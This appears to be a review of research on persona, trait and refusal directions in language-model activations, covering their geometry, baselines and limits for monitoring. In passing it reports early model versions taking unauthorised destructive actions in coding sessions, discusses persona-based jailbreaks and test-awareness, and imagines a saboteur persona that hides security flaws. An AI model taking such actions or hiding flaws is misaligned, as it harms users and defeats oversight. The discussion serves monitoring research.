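They tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, and most of the pairs that should be perpendicular nearly were. To their surprise, this was also true under the ordinary dot product. But the ordinary dot product made some errors, such as giving the contrast between common and rare words a high similarity to many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, it failed to capture the meaning of the concepts at all, while the causal version still worked. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) computes the matrix without first subtracting the mean word vector, and reports that subtracting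 it hardly changes the paper's main effect.

Finding that two concepts are perpendicular after rescaling by the covariance is poor evidence that the model keeps them separate. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 reply to this line of work, applies the same rescaling to emotion words. Words for joy, which one would expect to point away from sadness, come out roughly perpendicular to it. Categories of random nouns, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also produce right angles, as do random, untrained word vectors. The rescaling pushes vectors towards right angles, and most vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to begin with.

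This theory also may not apply to character vectors. It defines concepts by pairs of single words, and according to the reply, it's unclear how to define sycophancy that way. The theory covers only the last layer, so anyone applying the formula to character vectors from the middle of the network would need to show separately that it helps.

### Baselines for "near"

A cosine of 0.6 means little without a baseline, and the easiest baseline is random vectors. In a space of n dimensions, the cosines between random vectors average zero and have a typical size of 1/√n, which is about 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of the model Nadaf studied. Two random subspaces of k directions overlap by k/n on average, or 0.00078 for four directions in that model.

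Almost any two vectors derived from text will be more similar than the random baseline. Sun and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs of activations from their conversations and found an average cosine of 0.35 in Llama, 0.62 in Qwen and 0.21 in Mistral. Nadaf's control subspaces for writing style were also far above the random level. A similarity above the baseline shows that two vectors have something in common, but this may only be that both came from English text in the same chat format.

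Random directions are more useful for checking whether a direction's label is accurate. Herrmann and colleagues used projections onto their eight persona directions to predict whether a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The predictions were fairly good, but not clearly better than those from eight random directions. The activations evidently contained information about correctness, but little of it was specific to the persona directions.

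A matched control is a second pair of vectors that resembles the pair of interest in everything except that both vectors represent the same character. To judge the distance between a reviewer and a saboteur, a researcher could write two paraphrases of the reviewer's prompt and measure the distance between their vectors, using the same questions, layer and number of responses. If the reviewer and saboteur are no further apart than the two paraphrases, the measurement hasn't detected a difference in character.

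One can also measure the same character twice on separate data and take the cosine between the two results. This shows how high a similarity the method can reach when the character is the same. Sampling noise usually keeps it well below 1.

A study of speech shows how much this can change the interpretation. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) studied Moshi, a model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli ran recordings of ten speakers in angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices through the model, then computed a direction for each emotion by subtracting the mean activation for neutral speech from the mean for that emotion.

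When every average included all ten speakers, the directions for angry, happy and surprised speech were very similar. Kuli then compared directions built from one half of the speakers with directions built from the other half. The similarity between different emotions fell by about a third, which Kuli attributes to the directions no longer sharing speakers. Subtracting neutral speech should cancel a speaker's ordinary voice, but not their particular way of sounding angry or surprised. Some of the drop may also be noise, since each direction now came from half as many speakers.

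The split also shows how high a cosine to expect when two directions represent the same emotion. The angry direction from one half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the angry direction from the other half, and 0.60 with surprise. For happiness, the cosine was 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Anger and surprise are therefore almost as similar as the method could show them to be if they were the same emotion, although 0.60 alone might suggest that they are related but distinct. Sadness had a cosine with itself that was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

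The same precaution applies to written characters, with prompts and questions in place of speakers. With Lu and colleagues' data, one could build a role's vector from two of its five prompts and half the questions, then compare it with a vector from the other three prompts and the remaining questions. Splitting the responses at random would put the same prompt wording in both halves and make the character look more stable than it is.

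Kuli's results also show that subtracting what several vectors share can mislead. In the full data, angry and happy had a cosine of 0.69 at layer 24, which fell to −0.56 after Kuli removed the main direction common to the four emotions. Three of the four directions were nearly parallel, and removing the common part from three such vectors pushes their cosines towards −0.5 whatever they represent, for the same reason as in a small centred cast. The negative cosine therefore doesn't show that anger is the opposite of happiness. Removing the common part also weakened the angry direction's effect on the model's speech. When Kuli added the stripped direction to the model's activations, a classifier's average score for anger in the resulting speech was 0.016, compared with 0.184 for the original direction.

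### What cosine misses and a probe finds

The directions for anger, happiness and surprise nearly coincide in Moshi's activations, but a linear probe at layer 24 still identified the correct emotion 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The averages of two groups can therefore be close together even when individual activations contain enough information to separate the groups.

Sun and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in personas. They wrote 30 characters by hand, varying in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area, and had three chat models play them. Each persona held four conversations on each of five topics, which gave 600 conversations per model, each with 15 replies. The team recorded the activation at the last token before every reply, when the model had read the conversation so far but hadn't started to answer. They then tried to identify the persona from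 the activation in four ways:

- A linear probe learned from labelled examples.
- The ten labelled activations with the highest cosine similarity voted on the answer.
- The same vote took place after the team had reduced every activation to ten directions taken from the probe's weights, which they call the supervised subspace.
- The same vote took place with the first ten principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

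The labelled examples and test cases came from different conversations. The scores below are AUCs, which give the chance that a method ranks an activation from the right persona above one from a different persona. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine neighbours | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
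| Cosine neighbours, supervised subspace | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine neighbours, principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

In Qwen and Mistral, cosine neighbours did little better than guessing, even though the probe extracted much information about the persona from the same activations. Ten well-chosen directions out of 4,096 recovered more than half of the gap between the two in all three models, while ten principal components made the results slightly worse.

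Centring the activations changed the cosine scores by less than 0.005, and switching to Euclidean distance changed the scores by at most 0.02, so a shared offset isn't the explanation. More likely, the directions with the most variance mainly reflect things other than the persona, such as the topic. Those directions dominate a cosine, and principal components keep them. If that's right, a Mahalanobis distance might recover some of the loss, but the team didn't test one.

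The probe learned from labelled examples of the same 30 personas, an advantage that a distance measure normally lacks. The ten directions that separate these personas may not suit a new one. Each persona also had its own system prompt, which was still in the context when the team recorded the activations, so the probe may partly have detected traces of the prompt's wording.

The mismatch doesn't arise with every kind of label. The team repeated the test on 1,000 single sentences from film reviews, sorted into five grades of sentiment, and compared the results with those for personas sorted into five emotions. The supervised subspace raised the cosine score by 0.095 to 0.154 for the personas, but changed it by between −0.063 and 0.013 for the film reviews. Both datasets had five classes, so the number of classes can't explain the difference. The persona data had about nine times as many activations,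 but smaller gains of 0.046 to 0.081 remained when the team cut it to the same size. The persona data also differed in other ways, including its system prompts and long conversations, and the experiment can't show which of these differences matter.

The results failed two of the team's preregistered criteria. The first required the gain from the supervised subspace to change by no more than 0.05 between the first reply and the fifteenth, but in Llama it changed by 0.053. The second required the AUC within a fixed supervised subspace to change by no more than 0.03 over the conversation. The AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral, so these personas became harder to tell apart.

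Qwen and Mistral passed the first criterion only because, when the team analysed single turns, their gain was about zero at both the first reply and the fifteenth. Their gains in the table come from data pooled over many turns. The single-turn analyses had only 20 activations per persona, which may be too few to find the right directions. The failure of plain cosine is still clear in the pooled data, but the ten-direction remedy is less dependable than it looks in the table.

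All of these scores measure how well a method recognises a persona, not how the persona behaves. A method could identify all 30 characters perfectly while placing every pair at the same distance, which would make it useless for deciding whether a reviewer is closer to a bard or a saboteur. Sun and colleagues didn't compare how the personas behaved, so their results can't show that distances in the supervised subspace track similarity of behaviour any better than plain cosines do.

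## Distance from the default Assistant

A developer who has trained a helpful Assistant will want to know how far the model has moved from that character at any given moment. Lu and colleagues proposed measuring this with a single number, the model's position along a direction they call the Assistant Axis, which they computed in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A low value indicates a character unlike the Assistant much more reliably than a high value indicates one similar to it.

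### A map of the roles

The team started from its role vectors, the average activations of each model in roles such as reviewer, bard and saboteur. To find the main ways in which the roles differ, it used principal component analysis:

1. Subtract the mean of all the role vectors from each one.
2. Find the direction along which the results vary most. This is the first component.
3. Among all directions perpendicular to the first, find the one with the most variance, and continue in the same way.

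Each component accounts for a share of the total variance. If a few components account for most of it, a few numbers per role give a fair summary of how the roles differ.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | Informal to systematic | Solitary to relational |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | Collective to individual | Empathetic to blunt |
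| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | Collective to individual | Passionate to robotic |

The team chose these loose descriptions by looking at the roles at each end of a component. The first component was easier to name. It runs from bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants.

Gemma and Llama have different activation spaces, so one can't take the cosine between their first components. The team instead measured how closely each role aligned with a component in each model and correlated those values between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but no higher than 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and almost zero between either of them and Gemma.

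The team then placed the default Assistant on this map, scaling each component so that the lowest role was at 0 and the highest at 1. The Assistant was near the extreme on the first component, 0.03 from one end, but closer to the middle on the rest of the top ten, where it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end. The analysis hadn't used the Assistant's vector, so the largest difference between roles didn't have to line up with similarity to the Assistant.

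The way the vectors were built may have contributed to this result, though. A role could contribute two vectors, one from full role-play and one from responses in which the model still called itself an AI, so some of the variation in the map reflects how far the model had dropped its Assistant identity. A second map, built from 240 traits instead of roles, reduces this concern. Its first component runs from traits like calm and conscientious to traits like flippant and bitter, with correlations above 0.81 between models.

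### Computing the axis

The first component doesn't represent likeness to the Assistant in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, an older relative of the Llama model above, the default Assistant wasn't at either end of it. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the axis directly:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the fully role-played role vectors

The team uses the same questions for both averages and computes the axis separately at every layer. The cosine between the axis and the first component is above 0.60 at all layers of the three main models and above 0.71 at the middle layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are related but far from interchangeable. In the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Lu and colleagues no longer call the axis the leading component of the map,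 and describe it simply as a direction in activation space.

The formula would produce an axis for any set of roles, and the Assistant would always be further along it than the average role, so showing that the direction represents something in the model requires other evidence.

Some of the structure among role vectors comes from base models. When the base version of Gemma read the chat version's responses, the first three principal components of its role vectors had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version. The role vectors had cosines above 0.99 across the two versions, but this is less informative, because both versions had read the same words and the vectors still included what all roles share.

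The team also added the chat models' axis to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves as kinder and more helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly reflects helpful human characters from pretraining, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. This fits the persona selection model, but Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and Llama's less creative, which has little to do with helpfulness.

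### Moving a model along the axis

For chat models, the team chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. The models normally play these roles while saying that they are AIs. When steered away from the Assistant, they more often took on the role completely. For example, when asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own, but with steering it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

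When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen tended to invent human lives for itself, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign the model a character willing to help with harmful requests.

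Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so the team also tried a lighter intervention, activation capping. It changes an activation h only when the projection onto the axis v falls below a limit τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the limit is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 8, the formula leaves it unchanged. The team had to apply this at several layers at once to get a useful effect. They used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

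With the best settings, harmful answers to prompts of this kind fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work gives a reduction of roughly 50%. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the team tried many combinations of layers and limits and chose the best after seeing the results. The team then tested the chosen settings by replaying the user messages from several long conversations. In one of these, Qwen had originally encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind, and the capped model answered more cautiously.

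### Drift during a conversation

To see how the position changes without steering, the team had another language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. They then repeated the experiment with two other models as the user. All three target models stayed near the Assistant in coding conversations. They mostly did in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because some users asked for particular creative voices. Emotional and philosophical conversations moved every model towards the other end.

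The model's position depended more on the user's latest message than on its own previous position, although "drift" suggests a slow slide. A regression using only a numerical summary of that message explained 53–77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the position high. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature lowered it.

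This pattern could be partly due to subject matter. A reply about grief uses different words from a reply about software tests, whoever the speaker is. Using the same questions for the Assistant and the roles keeps the topics of those questions out of the axis, but a different topic could still shift a reply's projection onto it. One could check this by writing replies to a grieving user that stay firmly in the Assistant's character and measuring their projections.

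Coding sessions may also be less stable than these short conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context of a real 1,242-turn coding session at 12 points and asked models unrelated questions about themselves. A model asked for its favourite programming language might answer Python after the real session, but say that it has no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length.

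A judge scored how Assistant-like the answers were from 0 to 3. For 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop often appeared by the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Text from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so the history of this particular session wasn't the cause. These scores measure behaviour, and a model could become willing to name a favourite language without moving far along the Assistant Axis. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, but a stable position on the axis doesn't guarantee that the Assistant's manner has stayed the same.

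### Why position isn't distance

The relation between position and distance follows from Pythagoras. If a is the Assistant's vector, x is another character's and v is the unit vector along the axis, then

|x − a|² = (difference in position along v)² + (distance in all other directions)²

A character's distance from the Assistant is at least as large as the difference in their positions, but it can be larger. A character at exactly the Assistant's position could still be 10 units away.

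Unlike a distance, which can't be negative, a position can also be higher than the Assistant's own. Lu and colleagues set their capping limit from 912,000 responses, and report that the average default response was at about the 25th percentile. Taken at face value, this means that about three quarters of the responses were further towards the Assistant end than the average default response. That is hard to reconcile with the Assistant's place at the edge of the role map. One possible explanation is that the 912,000 include responses prompted to show traits such as calm, which may exaggerate the Assistant's manner.

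Distance from the Assistant only partly predicts how often a role gives harmful answers, so the other directions matter too. The team prompted models to play all 275 roles, had each role answer ten harmless questions, and followed each answer with harmful questions. The position of the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers that followed, so it accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in that rate. Roles near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the role. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

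This is good evidence that characters near the Assistant end tend to refuse openly harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about the saboteur who writes in a reviewer's dry tone. Such a character might refuse to explain ransomware but still leave a security flaw in the password check, and the experiment didn't test for that.

Ranking roles by cosine with the default Assistant puts different roles far away than ranking them along the first component does. In Llama, the five roles with the lowest cosine were the procrastinator, the fool, the hoarder, the narcissist and the zealot. The five at the far end of the first component were the ghost, the hermit, the wraith, the leviathan and the bard. The two lists have no role in common in Gemma or Qwen either. The first component isn't quite the Assistant Axis, and five roles are only a small part of each ranking. Still, the fool and the ghost seem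 to differ from the Assistant in different ways, and a single ranking can't show both.

The axis also depends on the list of roles, which the team developed with help from the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose two numbers describe a character, malice and theatricality. The Assistant is at (0, 0), a saboteur at (3, 0) and a bard at (0, 3), so each role is 3 units from the Assistant. If the list contains nine bards and one saboteur, the mean role is (0.3, 2.7). On the resulting axis, the bard is 2.98 below the Assistant and the saboteur only 0.33. With nine saboteurs and one bard, these two values swap.

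The real list contains many flamboyant and fantastical characters, so the real axis may be more sensitive to theatricality than to malice. The position of "saboteur" in Qwen is consistent with this, since it is one of the five roles closest to the blunt end of the third component, along with the hacker and the spy. Gemma's third component instead separates archaeologists and philosophers from teachers and tutors. So a difference that matters a great deal to a user may lie mainly along a minor component in one model and elsewhere in another.

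Adding more components would help only a limited amount, because the role map accounts for at most about a third of the variance in activations on ordinary chats. The rest would include topic and grammar, as well as any aspect of character that the 275 roles didn't bring out. Lu and colleagues think one direction probably doesn't fully describe the Assistant, and they suspect that part of its character is in the model's weights and never appears explicitly in activations.

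### What the Assistant shares with the characters it plays

A character can be far from the Assistant because it lacks something the Assistant has, or because it has something extra. Its position on one axis doesn't distinguish these cases, but a sparse autoencoder can help. This network rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used one to compare three situations in Gemma-3-4B: answering as the Assistant, playing a character and writing a story. The characters were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog.

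The team kept only features that were common, survived rewording of the prompts and differed between situations. It then steered the model with each feature, and a judge described the effect. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at an early, a middle and a late layer. Some made a character the model was playing behave more like the Assistant, for instance by repeatedly offering help. None of the 150 random control directions had this kind of effect.

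At the middle layer, the Assistant shared 44 features with the characters it played but only seven with the stories. Features for the Assistant's traits were active in an average of 82% of Assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples, but in at most 2.2% of stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a played character keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own tone and subject matter, while a character in a story lacks that core. A smaller set of tests on Llama-3.1-8B supported the main claims.

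The contrast with stories may be exaggerated. Most of the user messages were the same for the Assistant and the played characters, and they came from users expressing strong emotions. So a feature for comforting the user would be active in both cases and inactive when the user only asked for a story. The team had also discarded features that were about equally active everywhere, which removed some of what all three situations share.

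Played characters and stories share an early-layer feature that is usually inactive for the Assistant. It was active in every story and in at least 97.5% of samples for three of the four characters, but in only 4.3% of Assistant samples. Amplifying it makes the writing more vivid and immersive, while suppressing it makes the model sound like an Assistant trying to portray someone.

To measure this effect, Danilov and colleagues built an axis from the Assistant to the played characters. They say this axis is neither canonical nor unique. Amplifying features of this kind moved the model towards the characters, even when the features were active almost only in stories. A low position on such an axis may therefore not show whether the model has kept the Assistant's core.

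The immersive feature may also help explain drift. It was active in 23% of the Assistant's replies to users who expressed stress and 16.2% of replies to angry users, though nobody had asked for role-play. The feature became active immediately in Gemma, while a similar one in Llama became active over several turns. The team didn't measure these replies on Lu and colleagues' axis, so the connection to drift is still a hypothesis. The experiments also covered only four characters, and the 50-token replies were too short to show how well a character persists over time.

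Among the few characters compared, the teacher was closest to the Assistant in tone and subject matter, sharing features with it about twice as often as chance would predict at the middle and late layers. The robot was the furthest away on this measure at the late layer, at 0.37 times the chance rate. But it was the closest in traits and identity, because the features that produce the Assistant's own were strongest in the robot.

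## Reading a trait or refusal off a single direction

Projecting an activation onto a single direction is a quick way to estimate whether a model's next reply will flatter the user or refuse a dangerous request. A developer may need only that estimate, not a measure of how far the model has moved from its default Assistant. But much of the evidence for such readings comes from comparing extremes, such as a model told to flatter and a model told not to. A direction that easily separates those two may still fail to rank ordinary replies by how flattering they are.

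### What the number claims to measure

A reading is the projection of an activation onto a trait vector, and a higher reading should mean more of the trait. The scale has no natural zero, because whatever all activations have in common also projects onto the vector, so a reading has to be compared with reference values. Suppose prompts that ask for flattery average 12 along the flattery direction and prompts that forbid it average 2. A reading of 9 is then 70% of the way from the second average to the first. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses positive, negative and neutral prompts for each of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, to turn projections into a score from 0 to 100.

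Reading a trait off a single direction also assumes that the trait and its opposite are at two ends of one line. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2026), describes a test of this by Feng and colleagues. They extracted a separate vector for each end of the Big Five traits. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" had a cosine of −0.84, so one line describes both fairly well.

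Even on the right line, a point 70% of the way along may not mean 70% as much flattery. Zeng and colleagues added an "evil" vector from a related model to gpt-oss-20b. At the setting with the largest effect, the replies averaged 61.6 out of 100 for evil, with a spread of ±44.4. If that spread is a standard deviation, it is close to the largest possible for that average (48.6), so most replies must have scored near 0 or near 100. For a trait like this, a projection might be useful for predicting how often the trait will appear, but much less so for predicting how strong it will be when it does.

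### Forecasting a reply from its prompt

Chen and colleagues measured the projection at the last token of the prompt. According to Lambert, this projection predicts how strongly the model will express the trait in its reply, so a developer could flag a malicious answer before the model writes it.

How good the forecast looks depends on which prompts one compares. If half of the system prompts tell the model to be evil and the other half tell it to be kind, both the readings and the replies will differ greatly between the halves, so the correlation across all prompts will be high. Searching the prompts for the word "evil" would predict the replies just as well. It is harder to predict which of a thousand similar prompts, say from users who all want an opinion on their business plan, will get undeserved praise. The correlation within that group could be zero even if the correlation across all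 prompts is 0.9.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, checked readings of this kind in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for a tool that shows people what personality their custom chatbot is likely to have. For each of eight traits, another language model wrote 25 system prompts, five at each of five levels of the trait. The team projected the activation at each prompt's final token onto the trait vector, then fitted a straight line to the readings as a function of the requested level. The fit's R² is the share of the variation in the readings that the requested level accounts for.

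| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

These prompts covered the whole range from level 1 to level 5. If b is the slope of the line, V the variance of the requested levels and N the variance of the noise around the line, then

R² = b²V / (b²V + N)

Five equally common levels have a variance of 2. If every prompt were at level 3 or 4, the variance would be 0.25. With the same slope and noise, an R² of 0.90 would fall to 0.53, and an R² of 0.34 would fall to 0.06. A hallucination reading that is somewhat useful across all five levels would therefore be nearly useless for comparing two fairly similar prompts.

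The fits also compare the reading with the level the prompt requested, not with the model's replies. This may matter most for hallucination. Karny and colleagues attribute the weak fit to the complexity of the behaviour, which is hard to elicit consistently. A model's tendency to invent facts probably also depends on whether it knows the answer to the user's question, and a reading taken at the end of the system prompt can't reflect a question that comes later.

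The fits may also look slightly better than they are, because the team used the same regressions to choose the layer. Shorter prompts gave larger readings than longer ones with equivalent content, and the readings were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences.

The team then asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits, and concluded that the participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse. But the team judged the predictions against the projections, so where a person and a projection disagreed about a chatbot's empathy, the person may have been right.

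### Comparing similar situations

Researchers need a model's activations to take these readings, so outsiders can study only models whose weights are public. Most of those models are small, although Lu and colleagues computed trait vectors for models of up to 70 billion parameters. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on the developer.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of that model, includes one such analysis. It is useful because it compares readings within one kind of task. In some coding sessions, early versions of the model took unauthorised destructive actions, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. The investigators compared the steps just before such an action with the steps just before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar sessions. Projections onto persona vectors related to rigour were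 lower on average before the destructive actions.

Adding vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, so these directions seem to have some influence on the behaviour. More surprisingly, the emotion vectors gave higher readings for positive emotions before destructive actions, and adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made those actions more common. Someone monitoring only for hostility could have missed this warning sign.

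This is better evidence than a comparison of evil prompts with kind ones. But the comparison steps all led to a pause for thought, so the rigour vectors may predict deliberation rather than harm. A difference between averages also doesn't show that the reading could identify an individual session. The final version of the model might behave differently, since Anthropic says these actions had become much rarer by then.

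In the same document, a direction for awareness of being tested did worse. The investigators built it by comparing prompts that openly described a test with prompts that described the same situation without calling it a test. Its readings were noisy and only weakly correlated with those of a second method, in which a trained model describes activations in words. The second method can invent details, so the disagreement doesn't show which of the two was wrong. It does show that a direction can be built sensibly and labelled clearly without its readings being trustworthy.

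### Forecasting the effect of training data

Researchers can also use a trait direction to measure how training changes a model. They run the same text through the model before and after training, and the change in the average projection onto the direction is the model's shift along the trait. Anthropic compared the pretrained base model with a later version of Claude Mythos Preview this way, and found that the readings for rigour had risen while those for emotions were mostly similar. The company considers this consistent with post-training having taught the model to deliberate before it acts. A single comparison can't establish that larger shifts go with larger changes in behaviour. Testing that would require measuring both the shift and how strongly the model shows the trait in many fine-tuned models.

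Developers would rather know about a shift before they train. Lambert describes a method from Chen and colleagues that scores each training example by how far its activations differ from the original model's along the trait vector:

score = projection of the training example − projection of the original model

The subtraction matters because some subjects could give high readings whatever the answer. A question about a murder might project onto the "evil" direction even when a detective answers it. According to Lambert, the method flags examples likely to shift the model's character, including some that ordinary content filters miss. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the trait vector during fine-tuning, so that the model could fit the data without moving in that direction itself.

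*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested a related kind of screening on two training corpora, "instructed-false" and "immersive-false", that implanted the same seven false facts in different ways. The experimenters used eight directions for dark traits in Qwen3.6-27B, which perfectly separated held-out examples with each trait from those without it. For each false fact, they ran 70 matched question-and-answer templates from both corpora through the model and compared the projections onto the eight directions at the answers.

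Only the sycophancy direction separated the corpora on all seven facts, with the instructed-false corpus scoring 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations higher. So directions that were perfect on clear examples showed only modest differences between two real datasets. *Knowingly Wrong* cautions that a corpus written differently might not give the same signal.

The larger problem is that this kind of screening covers only the traits someone has thought of. If a dataset teaches a model to hide security flaws while keeping a polite, dry tone, readings for sycophancy and hostility may both look normal.

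### Traits with little left to predict

Some traits hardly vary in a model's ordinary replies, which leaves a reading with little to predict. The audit of 53 traits by Zeng and colleagues shows where this is likely. As described earlier, a natural trait is strong without any prompting, a steerable one starts lower and rises when researchers add its vector, and an intractable one resists the standard method. The proportions depend heavily on the kind of trait:

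| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General personality (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Schoolteacher (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| AI agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

If a model is resourceful in almost every reply, a projection onto "resourceful" can't correlate strongly with the resourcefulness of its replies, even if the direction is correct. The projection might still show when the model has become unusually passive. Steerable traits give a projection more variation to track, and many of them are traits a developer would want to monitor. In Qwen3-8B, adding the trait vector had the most effect for hyperbolic, impolite, protocol-rigid, hallucinating and enmeshed (overinvolved with a patient).

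A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the 17 therapist traits desirable and ten undesirable. All six traits that were natural in both models, including empathy and epistemic humility, were among the desirable seven, and none of the undesirable ten was natural. This suggests that the models' defaults follow what developers trained them towards, although the desirability ratings came from only one psychologist.

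Researchers can find out which traits are natural without a vector, by scoring the model's unprompted answers to 20–40 questions. This gave the same label as the full procedure for 92.5% of the traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. The labels describe how a model behaves with and without steering. The audit didn't test whether projections predict individual replies, and even a highly steerable trait can give poor readings.

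### The refusal direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. This direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, usually measured at the last token before the reply. Intervening along it changed whether the models refused, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

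A high reading could mean that a request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse it, since chat models refuse most openly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Testing the model on harmless questions that it mistakenly refuses, perhaps about how to kill a frozen computer process, and on harmful ones that it answers could separate these two explanations. The harmful and harmless requests may also differ in wording. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) uses 450 harmful requests from one public collection and 450 harmless ones from another, so its direction may partly reflect differences in wording between the collections.

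Later work complicated the idea of a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that refusal has several dimensions, and described it with what they call concept cones. A cone is the set of all sums

a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₖrₖ

in which r₁ to rₖ are directions and none of the weights a₁ to aₖ is negative. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular and both lead to refusal. An activation three units along r₂ has a projection of zero onto r₁, so someone who read only r₁ would wrongly expect the model to answer.

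### Comparing persona, refusal and the Assistant

Zhong and Li studied how the refusal direction relates to a model's character, using a character that is compliant rather than malicious. They instructed the model either to answer every question fully and directly or to be evasive, withhold information or refuse, and took the difference between the mean activations at the last prompt token under the two sets of instructions. They compared the resulting direction with the refusal direction and an Assistant Axis at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

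| Cosine between | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Largest with a random vector (absolute value) | 0.04 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the compliant direction points only slightly away from the refusal direction, at angles of about 100 and 106 degrees. This is surprising because the instructions on one side of the persona comparison explicitly asked for refusals, so one might expect a cosine near −1. Perhaps these models represent refusing because of an instruction differently from refusing because a request is dangerous. The refusal direction might also represent the danger of the request more than the refusal itself.

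Most of the cosines in the table are well above the random level, but that level is easy to exceed, and it comes from only one vector per model. A better baseline would be the cosines of unrelated traits, such as formality, with the compliant persona or refusal. Without such a baseline, the value of −0.06 in Qwen is hard to interpret.

The rows with the Assistant Axis also compare vectors from different positions, since that axis came from responses and the other two directions from the end of the prompt. This could make the cosines smaller than they would be at a common position. The axis was built from 88 traits instead of Lu and colleagues' 275 roles. It had a cosine of about 0.52 with the main direction along which those traits vary, so a single trait can be nearly perpendicular to the axis even when the traits as a group are clearly related to it.

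### Why a small cosine doesn't rule out an influence

A cosine determines how much adding one vector changes the reading along another at the same layer. If one adds a compliant vector of length a, and its cosine with refusal is −0.18, then

change in refusal reading = −0.18a

If the added vector has a length of 10, the reading falls by 1.8. That hardly matters if the reading was 20, but it removes almost all of a reading of 2. Zhong and Li argue from the small cosines that their persona vector can't suppress refusal just by cancelling it. Their argument would be stronger if they compared the drop with the original reading.

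At exactly 90 degrees the refusal reading doesn't change at all, but later layers can still combine the two directions. Suppose one unit in a later perceptron layer promotes the words of a refusal with strength

max(0, refusal reading − compliance reading)

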